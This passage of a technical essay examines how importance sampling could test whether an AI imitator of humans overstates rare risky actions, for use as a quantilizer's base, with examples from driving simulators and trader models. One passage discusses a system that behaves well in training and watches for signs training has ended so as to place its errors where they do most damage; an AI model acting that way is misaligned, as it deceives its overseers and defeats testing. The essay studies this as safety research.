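Investigators usually tune a proposal on a pilot sample, and reusing that sample for the final estimate can bias it. In an extreme case that Hesterberg describes, the proposal with the lowest estimated variance, among very flexible ones, puts all its probability on the actions already in the sample. A milder version arises when investigators try several proposals and report the estimate with the smallest apparent error. In the earlier example with the hidden options gambles, selecting estimates this way would discard the rare studies that found a gamble.

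Fresh draws remove this bias but can't repair a poor proposal. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, study a procedure that fits a proposal to one sample and then takes $n$ new draws from it. The estimate is unbiased whatever the first sample contained. If the aim is to approximate $g^*$, the target conditioned on the event, their bound on the average relative error becomes

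$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+(4nd)^{1/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $d$ is the expected total absolute difference between the fitted proposal and $g^*$. If $d$ is 0.1, the bound is 77 per cent for 1,000 draws and still 65 per cent for a million. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error will often be much smaller. But they also prove that, for a common type of fitted proposal, no rate of improvement holds for every target. However large $n$ is, some target leaves the average error above a fixed level.

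With a suitable defensive mixture, their bound again shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They recommend slowly reducing the defensive share as the pilot sample grows and the fitted proposal improves.

### A fixed share from the original distribution

A defensive mixture takes a share $b$ of its draws from the target $T$ and the rest from a specialised proposal $g_0$:

$$g(a)=b\,T(a)+(1-b)\,g_0(a).$$

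Since $g(a)$ is at least $b\,T(a)$, no weight can exceed $1/b$:

$$w(a)=\frac{T(a)}{b\,T(a)+(1-b)\,g_0(a)}\le\frac1b.$$

The cap on the weights also limits the variance. One factor of $w$ turns the proposal's probabilities back into the target's, so

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\mathbf 1_A w^2]=\sum_{a\in A}T(a)\,w(a)\le\frac pb, \qquad\text{and}\qquad n\,e^2\le\frac{1}{bp}-1.$$

Plain Monte Carlo needs $n\,e^2=1/p-1$, so for a rare event the mixture needs at most about $1/b$ times as many draws to reach the same $e$. With a defensive share of 10 per cent, the study needs at most about ten times as many draws as plain sampling, even if $g_0$ is useless.

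If $g_0$ is good, the mixture needs only slightly more draws, because it also gives every action at least $1-b$ times its probability under $g_0$, so the second moment rises by a factor of at most $1/(1-b)$. In the earlier example of a normal variable exceeding 4, the proposal centred at 4 needed about 450 draws for a relative error of 10 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent defensive share raises this to about 510. For the badly placed proposal centred at 9, the same share reduces the number from 92 million to about 19 million, which is still more than the 3.2 million that plain sampling would need.

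Hesterberg generally takes a share $b$ of between 10 and 50 per cent of the $n$ draws from the target, and finds that the exact value matters little unless it is close to zero. Taking exactly $nb$ draws from the target, instead of choosing the distribution at random for each draw, slightly improves precision.

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes a stronger guarantee due to Owen and Zhou. The probabilities in each component of the mixture must add up to 1, so the method adjusts the estimate when a sample gives a different total. With the best adjustment, the variance is no higher than it would be using only the draws from the best component, even if the investigators don't know which component that is.

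Angell and colleagues blend the original language model into the altered copy at every token. If the original's share is $b$, this only limits the weight of an $L$-token output to $b^{-L}$, which is about $10^{15}$ for equal shares and 50 tokens. Investigators can lower the limit to $1/b$ by choosing one of the two models at the start, generating the whole output with it, and computing the weight from the full mixture, whichever model they chose.

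### What the cap leaves out

A study can miss a region entirely even when the weights are capped. Suppose an imitator gambles through options nine times in a million decisions, and $g_0$ never does. With a 10 per cent defensive share, a study of 1,000 draws contains 100 ordinary ones, and the chance that they include an options gamble is about one in 1,100. Raising this chance to 95 per cent takes 3.3 million draws, ten times as many as plain sampling needs. A human study has the same limitation if only a small share of its trials use contexts drawn from $D$.

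Investigators can improve a mixture proposal by aiming a component at each way the event can happen. In Hesterberg's example, an electricity company deciding how much oil to store for the winter had about a 0.3 per cent chance of running out. A mixture of the original distribution and a single proposal was about 12 times as efficient as plain sampling at estimating this probability. Giving each combination of winter months that could cause a shortage its own component raised the efficiency to about 55 times that of plain sampling. Three months have only seven such combinations, so they were easy to list in full. Hera He and Art Owen describe similar mixtures for power systems and financial positions, but there the components cover only the failure mechanisms "of which we are aware".

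*From Minimax Optimal Importance Sampling to Uniformly Ergodic Importance-tempered MCMC* (Zhou, 2025) shows that when importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, the target itself is the proposal with the lowest worst-case variance, unless one outcome has a probability above one half. An investigator who does not know where the event lies therefore has no reason to prefer another proposal to sampling directly from the target.

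### Does a good proposal require a good imitator?

If savings depend on knowing where rare human actions occur, we can ask where that knowledge would come from. This leads to an argument that the whole approach is circular:

1. People take tail actions too rarely for plain sampling, so investigators need a proposal that makes these actions more common.
2. A proposal saves samples only if it resembles the target's behaviour within the event.
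3. For the human rate, the target is human behaviour, so the proposal must resemble what people do when they take tail actions.
4. A distribution that resembles rare human behaviour is an imitator of the human tail.
5. Nobody knows whether a learned imitator is accurate in the tail, which is why investigators wanted a check.

Investigators would then need an accurate imitator of the human tail before they could check another imitator. They would need a third to confirm that the second is accurate, and so on.

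Arbital's online article *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* supports the last premise. It says that even if a computer could imitate a person efficiently, there may be no efficient probabilistic model that provably assigns high probability to the person's actions. It adds that it is hard to tell when such a model performs badly in absolute terms.

The argument's weak point is how much resemblance it demands. A proposal has to cover the event, but it can get the proportions badly wrong because the weights correct them. Suppose it gives every action in the event at least $1/c$ of that action's probability under $g^*$. Then

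$$n\,e^2=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{g^*(a)^2}{g(a)}-1\le c\sum_{a\in A}g^*(a)-1=c-1.$$

With $c=100$, reaching a relative error of 10 per cent takes at most 9,900 draws, however rare the event is. A proposal can therefore be useful even if it produces some tail actions a hundred times too rarely, an error that would be unacceptable in an imitator.

This reply works for the imitator's rate $m$, because anyone with the model can compute $M(a|x)$ and therefore the weights. It fails for human actions, whose weights would be $H(a|x)/g(a)$. An altered model might write 1,000 plausible reckless trades, but without $H(a|x)$ nobody could use them to estimate how often people make such trades.

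The same reply applies to contexts, because their weights, $D(x)/g(x)$, contain no human probabilities. If a study gives every context at least $1/c$ of its share under the best design, it needs at most about $c$ times as many trials as that design. The imitator's estimate of where people take risks can therefore be quite inaccurate and still be useful for choosing contexts.

But the study has to cover the contexts in which people take tail actions, and the imitator may be wrong about some of them. Only $D$ itself is sure to cover them all. Investigators can therefore always end the regress by drawing contexts from $D$, but they then need as many trials as plain sampling.

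### Overstated actions and missing actions

Investigators can find actions whose probability an imitator overstates by sampling from the imitator, without an accurate model of people, because those actions appear too often in its output. If the imitator takes an action once in 10,000 decisions and people take it once in a million, 30,000 samples from the imitator have a 95 per cent chance of containing it. Investigators can then use the replay recipe to check whether people do the same in those contexts. Overstated probabilities are also the errors that most threaten a quantilizer's safety guarantee.

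The imitator's samples are a poor guide to behavior that people show but the imitator rarely or never does. Suppose traders stop all trading once in 10,000 decisions because something looks wrong, but the imitator does so once in 100 million. Its 30,000 samples will almost certainly contain no such stop, so the investigators will have no reason from the samples to test for one. A 0.01-quantilizer built on this imitator would stop at most once in a million decisions.

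To find missing actions, investigators can sample from people instead, searching records of human decisions held out of training for actions with a very low $M(a|x)$. With 30,000 records, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one stop, and the imitator's low probability for it would reveal the error. For an action that people take once in a million decisions, they would need three million records to have the same chance. This is plain sampling again, although existing records may cost much less than new trials.

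### Conditions that no search reproduces

An imitator's tail actions may also depend on a condition that never arises in testing. Suppose it gambles only when the context contains a particular 20-digit number. There are $10^{20}$ such numbers, and a near miss has no effect, so the cross-entropy method has no partial successes to guide its search. If the condition is an event that hasn't happened yet, a context distribution built from past records assigns it a probability of zero.

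Demski and Garrabrant use a simple model to show how badly testing can fail. Someone needs a program that prints only ones, can't understand its code, and has to decide whether to trust it by watching its output, but some programs print ones for a very long time before printing a zero. Among programs of length $L$ that ever print a zero, the longest wait is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function of $L$, so in the worst case no computable schedule of tests is long enough. Limiting the programs to fast ones does not help, because a program can wait much longer with only slightly more code.

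Demski and Garrabrant are especially concerned about a system that behaves well during training and looks for signs that training has ended. Ordinary errors fall more or less at random, but such a system could place its errors where they do the most damage. Their argument covers arbitrary programs in the worst case, and it does not show that training an imitator would produce such a system.

An imitator can fail in new conditions without any such strategy. The earlier result showed that, after a simple unprecedented event, ideal imitators still give some probability to things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

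A hidden condition matters more the more often it arises in use. If the condition is a specific 20-digit number that appears only by chance, it adds almost nothing to $m$. A condition is dangerous if it is absent from the tests but common afterwards, such as any date after the release, or if somebody can bring it about on purpose. In both cases the tested $D$ differs from the real one, and no choice of proposal can correct for that.

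### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose making an imitator trustworthy through its design instead of by sampling its tail. Their imitator keeps many models of the person and updates the weight of each one as it observes the person's decisions. Before each decision, it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
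2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Call this $I(a|x)$.
3. Take each action with probability $I(a|x)$. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the person to choose.

Suppose the imitator has kept two models of a trader. In the first, the trader holds 60 per cent of the time, sells 39 per cent and gambles 1 per cent. In the second, the trader holds 70 per cent of the time and sells 30 per cent. The imitator itself holds 60 per cent of the time, sells 30 per cent and asks for help the remaining 10 per cent, so it never gambles on its own.

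If one of the models it has kept is exactly right about the person, then $I(a|x)\le H(a|x)$ for every action. The imitator's unaided actions can't overstate the human rate in any context, including one that has never occurred before. A quantilizer that uses these probabilities as its base, and asks for help when they add up to less than $q$, satisfies

$$Q(a)\le\frac{I(a|x)}{q}\le\frac{H(a|x)}{q}.$$

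This is the original guarantee, which is relative to people rather than to a model of them. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for agents with a KL budget. Any policy within a given number of nats of this imitator is within the same number of nats of the person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that, with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model always stays among those kept, where $w$ is its initial weight. Setting $\alpha$ to a thousandth of $w$ makes this probability at least 99.9 per cent. They also prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite expected sum, so requests become rarer but may never stop. For example, the theorem allows the probability of asking at decision $t$ to be $1/\sqrt t$, which means about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions.

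One experiment tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. A client would quit after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer followed the usual pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

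The guarantee is much weaker for events that unfold over many decisions. When the imitator asks for help, the person may take the action, so the action's total probability at a single decision can be up to twice the human probability. Over 100 decisions, this reasoning alone would allow the probability to grow by a factor of $2^{100}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a bound that grows more slowly with time, but it shrinks very slowly as the human probability falls. With 17 possible actions (as in the travel example), an initial weight close to 1, and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound for 100 decisions falls below 1 only if the human probability is below about $e^{-18{,}000}$.

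All these results assume that one of the models matches the person exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires estimating $w$, and they have no general method for doing so. If the models include every program that runs within a reasonable time, the calculation is possible in principle but far too large to carry out.

The obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Ten networks trained on the same records might all give a probability of one in 10,000 to an action that people take once in a million decisions. The lowest estimate would still overstate the human rate a hundredfold, and because the estimates match, nothing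 would prompt the imitator to ask for help.

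## What have tests of imitated human drivers shown?

Only outside evidence about people can reveal an error that several imitators share, and such evidence exists for driving. Researchers have trained imitators on recorded traffic, used importance sampling to study rare events in the traffic they produce, and compared some of the results with police records of crashes. Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021 show about three crashes per million miles. Measuring that rate to within 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes, or 33 million miles of driving. Michigan's drivers have already covered that distance, which would take one car 127 years of non-stop driving at 30 miles an hour.

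The imitators in this work supply the traffic around a self-driving car. Let $z$ be everything the other drivers do on one simulated trip, and $M(z)$ its probability under the driver models. The car's crash rate per trip is then

$$\sum_z M(z)\,P(\text{crash}\,|\,z).$$

Importance sampling draws $z$ from a distribution that makes dangerous situations more likely. The weights correct for that change, but not for differences between $M$ and real drivers. If the car crashes only when someone cuts in sharply, and the simulated drivers do this ten times too often, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too high.

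### An early highway simulator

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues built such a system for *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They trained several driver models on public recordings of American highway traffic (the NGSIM data) and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer, so that each simulation sampled a slightly different driving style. Five of these simulated cars shared two kilometres of road with the car under test. The rare event was a time to collision below a chosen threshold.

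The cross-entropy method then searched for a proposal. It could change the cars' starting positions and speeds, and could shift the average of each network weight by at most 0.01, a limit meant to keep the drivers realistic. Under the proposal it found, other cars boxed in the car under test, and the cars behind it were about 20 per cent faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that this sped up testing by a factor of 2 to 20, which is how many times more dangerous events the proposal produced than plain sampling. The gain in precision was sometimes smaller. For a test car that used laser distance readings instead of a camera, they estimated the following numbers of dangerous events per million simulations, with standard errors:

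| Time to collision below | 1.3 million plain simulations | 100,000 plain simulations | 100,000 from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The proposal helped with the two rarer events but barely helped with the others. The search also took 500,000 simulations, which are not counted in the table. Using all 600,000 simulations for plain sampling would have given a standard error of about 5 for the rarest event, smaller than the proposal's 9. A second test car steered by camera, and its simulations ran 15 times slower. Its search took only 20,000 simulations, so importance sampling made more sense for that car.

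All the numbers in the table describe simulated drivers. O'Kelly and colleagues say that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the base distribution can be estimated. They add that a wrong base distribution can still help to find dangerous situations. This is true, since an engineer can fix a fault without knowing how often it will occur.

### Evidence that the drivers were realistic

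O'Kelly and colleagues relied on an earlier test of a closely related model as evidence that their drivers were realistic. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) used 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two Californian highways. They trained a driver model together with a classifier for distinguishing the model's actions from people's, and rewarded the model when the classifier mistook its actions for a person's. Unlike maximum likelihood, this method tests actions that the model produces and people don't, although the classifier can only learn about actions that come up in training.

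They then simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each and compared the model with the recordings on speed, acceleration, turning, lane changes, hard braking and collisions. Their best model was the closest match to people on the summary measures of behaviour, except for hard braking. It understated hard braking, one of the few unusual actions in the comparison, because it "rarely takes extreme actions".

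It is impossible to tell from the collision counts whether the model crashed too often. The other cars mostly replayed their recorded paths and did not always react when the simulated driver did something new, which inflated the counts. A hand-written controller that should never crash collided about as often as the best model. The test was also far too short to measure a realistic crash rate. Its 20,000 scenes add up to at most 56 hours, or about 1,700 miles at 30 miles an hour. Real drivers with Michigan's average crash rate would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash over that distance.

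In their paper, O'Kelly and colleagues do not compare the imitated drivers' tail probabilities with crash records. They also assumed part of the base distribution. Every car started at between 10 and 20 metres per second, so no simulation could begin with a stopped car in a fast lane.

Later simulators had similar gaps. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) checked speeds, following distances and the number of lane changes, all features of ordinary driving. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports estimating accident rates orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling, with the same accuracy. But it measured accuracy against plain sampling from the same simulated traffic, which tests the proposal distribution but not whether the simulated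 drivers behave like real ones.

### Modelling the tail from ordinary driving

One way to improve the tail is to train for it directly. Tee, De Candido and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions*, trained networks to predict how hard a following driver might accelerate, using drone recordings of German highways. For a quantile level $\alpha$, a true acceleration $a$ and a prediction $\hat a$, the training loss is

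$$\max\{\alpha(a-\hat a),\ (\alpha-1)(a-\hat a)\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.99$, the loss for guessing too low is 99 times the loss for guessing too high by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore the acceleration that drivers exceed 1 per cent of the time.

Using a separate network for each level gave a lower loss in the tails than a model that assumed a normal distribution, by 3 per cent at the 99 per cent level and 14 per cent at 99.9 per cent. A more flexible model that learned all the levels together had four times the separate network's loss at 99.9 per cent, possibly because training seldom sampled such high levels.

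Tee and colleagues concentrate on levels around 99 per cent because their data are insufficient for much higher ones, a limit they say their approach cannot overcome. Crashes are much rarer than events at these levels. At 60 miles an hour, a mile takes 1,500 frames of their recordings, so three crashes per million miles is about two per billion frames. An acceleration in the top 1 per cent would occur every four seconds if frames were independent. The levels for single moments also don't apply to whole trips, because a driver who accelerates at the 99 per cent level at every step soon reaches a situation much rarer than one in 100.

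Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, used a theory of decision-making to extend the data instead. In their model, a driver cutting into a lane cares about the gap to the next car, the time to collision and making progress. The probability of an action grows exponentially with $\lambda u$, where $u$ is how well the action serves one of these aims and $\lambda$ is how closely the driver pursues that aim. A negative $\lambda$ describes a driver who tends to choose the worse option, such as a smaller gap. By searching over these settings, they estimated a rare-event probability 33 per cent faster than with the cross-entropy method and about 10,000 times faster than with plain sampling.

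The settings are easy to interpret, but the tail probabilities now depend on the theory. Drivers who choose small gaps and drivers who fail to see the other car may look alike in ordinary data but have very different crash rates. Failures to notice something are the largest category, at about 41 per cent, in the crash research that later simulators use.

### Matching a simulator to crash records

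Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, compared an imitator's crashes with real ones at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors tracked every vehicle. Their network learned to predict the drivers' next movements. It reproduced ordinary driving well but crashed far too often, even though they too had trained it against a classifier. Its overstatement ratio was therefore very large for crashes, which people rarely cause. In their tests, the correction described below reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

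The correction works while the simulation is running. Whenever the network predicts a crash in the next 0.4 seconds, the simulator lets it happen with an acceptance probability $u$. Otherwise, a second network, trained on a simple rule that pushes vehicles apart, changes their movements to avoid it. If the simulated crash rate is $m$ and the real one is $h$, the next acceptance probability is

$$u_{\text{new}} = u_{\text{old}}\,\frac{h}{m},$$

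and Yan and colleagues repeat this until the rates agree. They then adjust $u$ for each type of crash, multiplying it by the type's share of real crashes and dividing by its share of simulated ones. Suppose that the right overall acceptance probability is one in 1,000, and that rear-end collisions make up 20 per cent of simulated crashes but 40 per cent of real ones. The simulator would then accept one in 500 predicted rear-end collisions and one in 1,333 of the others.

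After calibration, the simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, 3 per cent more than the real rate of 1.21. Since Yan and colleagues had tuned it to match the crash rate and crash types, this agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. The distributions of crash severity, distance between vehicles in near misses, and time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it were also close to the real ones. These results are better evidence of the simulator's realism because the calibration had not targeted them. Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier simulator whose crash statistics had been compared with real ones.

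The correction gives every predicted crash of a given type the same chance of going ahead, so the original network still determines the circumstances in which that type occurs. If the network produces rear-end collisions mainly in light traffic, but people have them mainly in heavy traffic, the corrected simulator will produce the right number of rear-end collisions but still mainly in light traffic. Yan and colleagues checked crashes at only one roundabout. For a second one, in Germany, they compared only ordinary driving.

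### Scaling human errors

Liu, Wang and colleagues extended the approach to a whole road network in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which they later presented in two parts. They adjust the causes of crashes instead of filtering the crashes themselves. In *Part I* (2026), each simulated driver has a small probability at every step of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can lead to a dangerous lane change, a missed red light or a failure to give way.

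Let $C_{k,i}$ be how much error $i$ contributes to crashes of type $k$, and $f_i$ the factor by which the calibration scales that error's probability. The predicted rate of crash type $k$ is then

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i C_{k,i}\,f_i.$$

The calibration uses the factors that bring these predictions closest to the crash records. It assumes that doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes, which is true only for small changes. Each round therefore keeps the factors between 0.5 and 2 and is followed by a new simulation.

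The resulting simulator had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Its mix of crash types was also close to Ann Arbor's. But the simulator uses the roads of Mcity, a closed test site with three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights, while the 3.00 figure is an average for Michigan. The roundabout in Yan and colleagues' study had a crash rate per mile about 65 times that average, although it was one of the worst in the state. An accurate simulation of drivers at Mcity might therefore have a much higher crash rate than the average. Liu and colleagues had no real data to check the simulator's traffic density, speeds or waits at lights.

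Different combinations of errors can also give the same crash rate. Suppose that looking away and misjudging speed each cause 1.5 rear-end collisions per million miles. Halving the first rate and raising the second by half leaves the total at three. But a self-driving car that copes well with inattentive drivers and badly with drivers who misjudge its speed would do worse in the second case.

Liu and colleagues used the simulator to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. At each dangerous moment, they made risky manoeuvres more likely for the one vehicle posing the greatest threat, then weighted the results to correct for this. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In several crashes, Autoware had the right of way and did not slow down for a driver who pushed into a roundabout, so the estimate depends on how often the simulated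 drivers do that. Even if the simulated traffic made Autoware crash ten times too often, its crash rate would still be about 100 times the human rate. For a car roughly as safe as a human driver, an error of that size would determine whether it appeared safer or more dangerous than people.

### Making the crashes themselves realistic

A simulator can produce the right number of crashes and still get the seconds before impact wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called CrashSim. Given a recorded traffic scene, a model that interprets images and text uses national statistics on crash types to identify a conflict that might develop. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash from a small library and uses its timing and relative motion to guide a trajectory generator.

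Peng and colleagues measured the effect of each part by removing it:

| Measure | Without the part | Full system | Real crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the crash sequence spent on an emergency response (part removed: retrieved crashes) | 12% | 22% | 32% |
| Mismatch in crash types, from 0 to 1 (part removed: scene-reading model) | 0.281 | 0.093 | 0 |

The mismatch in crash types fell from 28 to 9 per cent, measured by total variation distance, which is the share of crashes that would have to change type for the two distributions to agree. Retrieving real crashes halved the gap in emergency responses, but the full system's drivers still spent too little time trying to avoid the collision. Lane-change crashes also remained too common, because the original scenes contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

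CrashSim is designed to produce crashes, so it cannot estimate how often they happen. The real crashes used to guide it also appear to come from the same sources as those used to evaluate it, which makes it easier for its simulated crashes to match the real ones.

### The limits of crash records

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, warn that a simulator can do well on overall statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people. One reason is that simulators usually vary conditions independently. A slippery road, late braking and poor visibility may each occur at the right rate but coincide too rarely. Checking the total number of crashes would not reveal this, nor would checking the number of each type if the types are defined without regard to weather.

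Police reports miss 30 to 40 per cent of minor crashes, so the true rate of these crashes is about 1.4 to 1.7 times the recorded one. This gap is much larger than the 2 or 3 per cent by which the calibrated simulators differ from the records. In a check of an imitator, underreporting makes $h$ too low and the overstatement ratio too high, which is the safer direction. But a developer who tunes a simulator to the records will make its drivers too careful.

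Most reports also contain little detail about what the drivers did just before impact. Detailed recordings exist, but even a large American study that put sensors in volunteers' cars captured only one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor. That leaves few examples of any one combination of junction, weather, traffic and type of driver. Crash records can therefore provide an average human crash rate without new trials, but usually not $h(x)$, the rate in a particular context.

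### Tasks without such records

Yan and colleagues' acceptance step would work for other imitators if the rate at which humans take the action were known. Suppose an imitator of traders takes a recognisable gamble at rate $m$ and people take it at a lower rate $h$. A filter could allow each gamble with probability $h/m$ and otherwise make the imitator choose something else. The gamble's rate would fall to $h$, and a quantilizer built on the filtered imitator would take it at a rate of at most $h/q$. A brokerage might be able to find $h$ in its order logs.

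Many tasks lack the records that exist for driving. Crashes leave damage, injuries and insurance claims, and traffic surveys show how many miles people drove without one. An imitator of a human assistant might occasionally send a manipulative message, but nobody has counted how often people in the same position do so, or how often they were in that position. Without both numbers, investigators have no human rate for the imitator to match, and they need new trials.

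Crash records also list outcomes that drivers wanted to avoid, whereas a quantilizer selects actions with high scores. If shorter journeys scored higher, a quantilizer over human driving would favour squeezing through small gaps and racing through changing lights. These manoeuvres usually end without a collision, so a simulator could match every crash statistic and still greatly overstate how often people attempt them. Roadside sensors could count them at a few sites, as they counted near misses in Ann Arbor, but most human work is done where there are no such sensors.

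## What would a completed check establish?

After running their own human trials, developers have estimates of $m$ and $h$ for each event they tested and must decide whether to build a quantilizer on the imitator.

### How the guarantee weakens

Let $K$ be a factor such that the imitator never gives an action more than $K$ times its human probability. Since a quantilizer multiplies the probabilities in its base by at most $1/q$,

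$$Q(a)\le\frac{M(a|x)}{q}\le\frac{K\,H(a|x)}{q}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\frac{K}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c].$$

If $K$ is 1.5, the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 150 times that from people, instead of 100 times. Designers can restore the limit of 100 by sampling from the top 1.5 per cent of actions. For an agent with a KL budget, the same factor adds at most $\log K$ nats (0.41 here) to its divergence from people.

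*when to use quantilization*, an online essay, explains that the guarantee depends on the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the base's. With people as the base, that ratio is at most $K/q$. If the imitator sometimes does something that people never do, $K$ is infinite. Carey includes a theorem showing that an agent that takes an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee unless the harm an action can do is limited.

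Nobody can measure $K$ for every action, so a check estimates $m/h$ for chosen events, and the bound $K\,h(x)/q$ then applies only to those events. If the concern is a plan with several steps, the event should be the whole plan, because errors in the steps multiply. An imitator that overstates the probability of each of ten successive steps by a factor of 1.5 overstates the probability of the plan by a factor of about 58.

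### Passing and failing

Suppose investigators put 90 people in a group of contexts where the imitator takes the action 10 per cent of the time, with one person per context. If nobody takes the action, the human rate there is probably below 3.3 per cent by the rule of three, which would mean the imitator overstates it at least threefold.

A pass needs a lower bound on $h$, and investigators can only get one by seeing people take the action. Suppose that 20 people out of 200 do. The lower bound is the rate at which 20 or more events would occur in only 5 per cent of studies:

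$$\sum_{k=20}^{200}\binom{200}{k}h^k(1-h)^{200-k}=0.05.$$

The solution is 6.7 per cent, so the imitator overstates the human rate by a factor of at most $10/6.7$, or about 1.5. The following table gives exact bounds for these and two other results. Each bound separately has 95 per cent confidence.

| People who took the action | Lower bound on $h$ | Upper bound on $h$ | Overstatement ratio $m/h$ |
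|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 90 | 0 | 3.3% | at least 3.1, with no upper limit |
| 1 of 90 | 0.06% | 5.2% | 1.9 to 176 |
| 9 of 90 | 5.3% | 16.8% | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| 20 of 200 | 6.7% | 14.2% | 0.7 to 1.5 |

If designers can tolerate a $K$ of 2, the imitator passes when the lower bound on $h$ is above 5 per cent and fails when the upper bound is below 5 per cent. With 200 trials, it passes if there are 16 or more events and fails if there are four or fewer, while five to 15 events are inconclusive. An accurate imitator passes 86 per cent of the time, and one that overstates the rate tenfold fails 95 per cent of the time. But one that overstates it threefold gets an inconclusive result in about 80 per cent of studies.

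These calculations treat $m$ as known. If investigators estimated it from 1,000 runs with 100 events, it could be as high as 12.0 per cent. Using a 97.5 per cent bound for each rate keeps the overall confidence at 95 per cent, but raises the limit on the ratio to $12.0/6.2$, or 1.9. With 10,000 events in 100,000 runs of the imitator, they can use a 99.9 per cent bound on $m$ and leave nearly all the permitted error to the human trials, which lowers the limit to 1.53. Gemma-2 would take under an hour and a half to complete those runs at the earlier speed.

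A quantilizer with $q=0.25$ takes the action at most 40 per cent of the time in these contexts. After the result of 20 in 200, designers know that this is at most six times the human rate, whereas a perfect imitator would have limited it to four times. After the result of zero in 90, they know that a quantilizer based on people's own actions would take the action at most 13 per cent of the time, so their quantilizer may take it three times as often as they intended.

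With $q=0.01$, the limit $m(x)/q$ is above 1, so the quantilizer may take the action every time. The same would be true of a quantilizer over people who take the action 10 per cent of the time. A pass shows that the imitator resembles people, but designers still have to ask whether people are safe enough to quantilize over.

If people take the action once in a million decisions in every context, investigators need about 20 million trials to see it 20 times. A pass is therefore realistic only if they can find contexts where people take the action fairly often.

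### Errors inside an event that matches

An imitator can match people on an event and still be badly wrong about its parts. Let the event be that a trader puts more than half the fund into one position, and suppose that both people and the imitator do this 10 per cent of the time:

| Position | People | Imitator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 9.9% | 5% | 0.5 |
| One company's options | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
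| Either | 10% | 10% | 1 |

If the utility function ranks buying the options highest, a 0.05-quantilizer over people would buy them 2 per cent of the time, while one over the imitator would buy them every time, because these purchases make up exactly the top 5 per cent of the imitator's distribution. The check on the whole event would probably have passed this imitator.

Investigators could notice the problem in the data they already have. If people chose options as often as the imitator does, the chance that all 20 of them chose bonds would be about one in a million. But the investigators would have to think of dividing the event this way, and there are countless other ways to divide it.

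*Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can check every part at once from samples alone. Its example compares uniformly random strings of bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The generator can produce only a tiny share of all strings, so it gives each of those a far higher probability than the uniform distribution does, yet no efficient test can tell the two sources apart. The uniform distribution is completely known in this example, so a developer's ability to compute $M(a|x)$ would not remove the difficulty.

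Gopalan and colleagues recommend naming a collection of sets in advance and seeking accuracy only on those. They also warn that estimated ratios can have the right average on every named set and still be wrong by any factor about how the true ratio varies inside a set. To address this, they propose dividing all outcomes into groups with similar ratios and checking each named set separately within each group.

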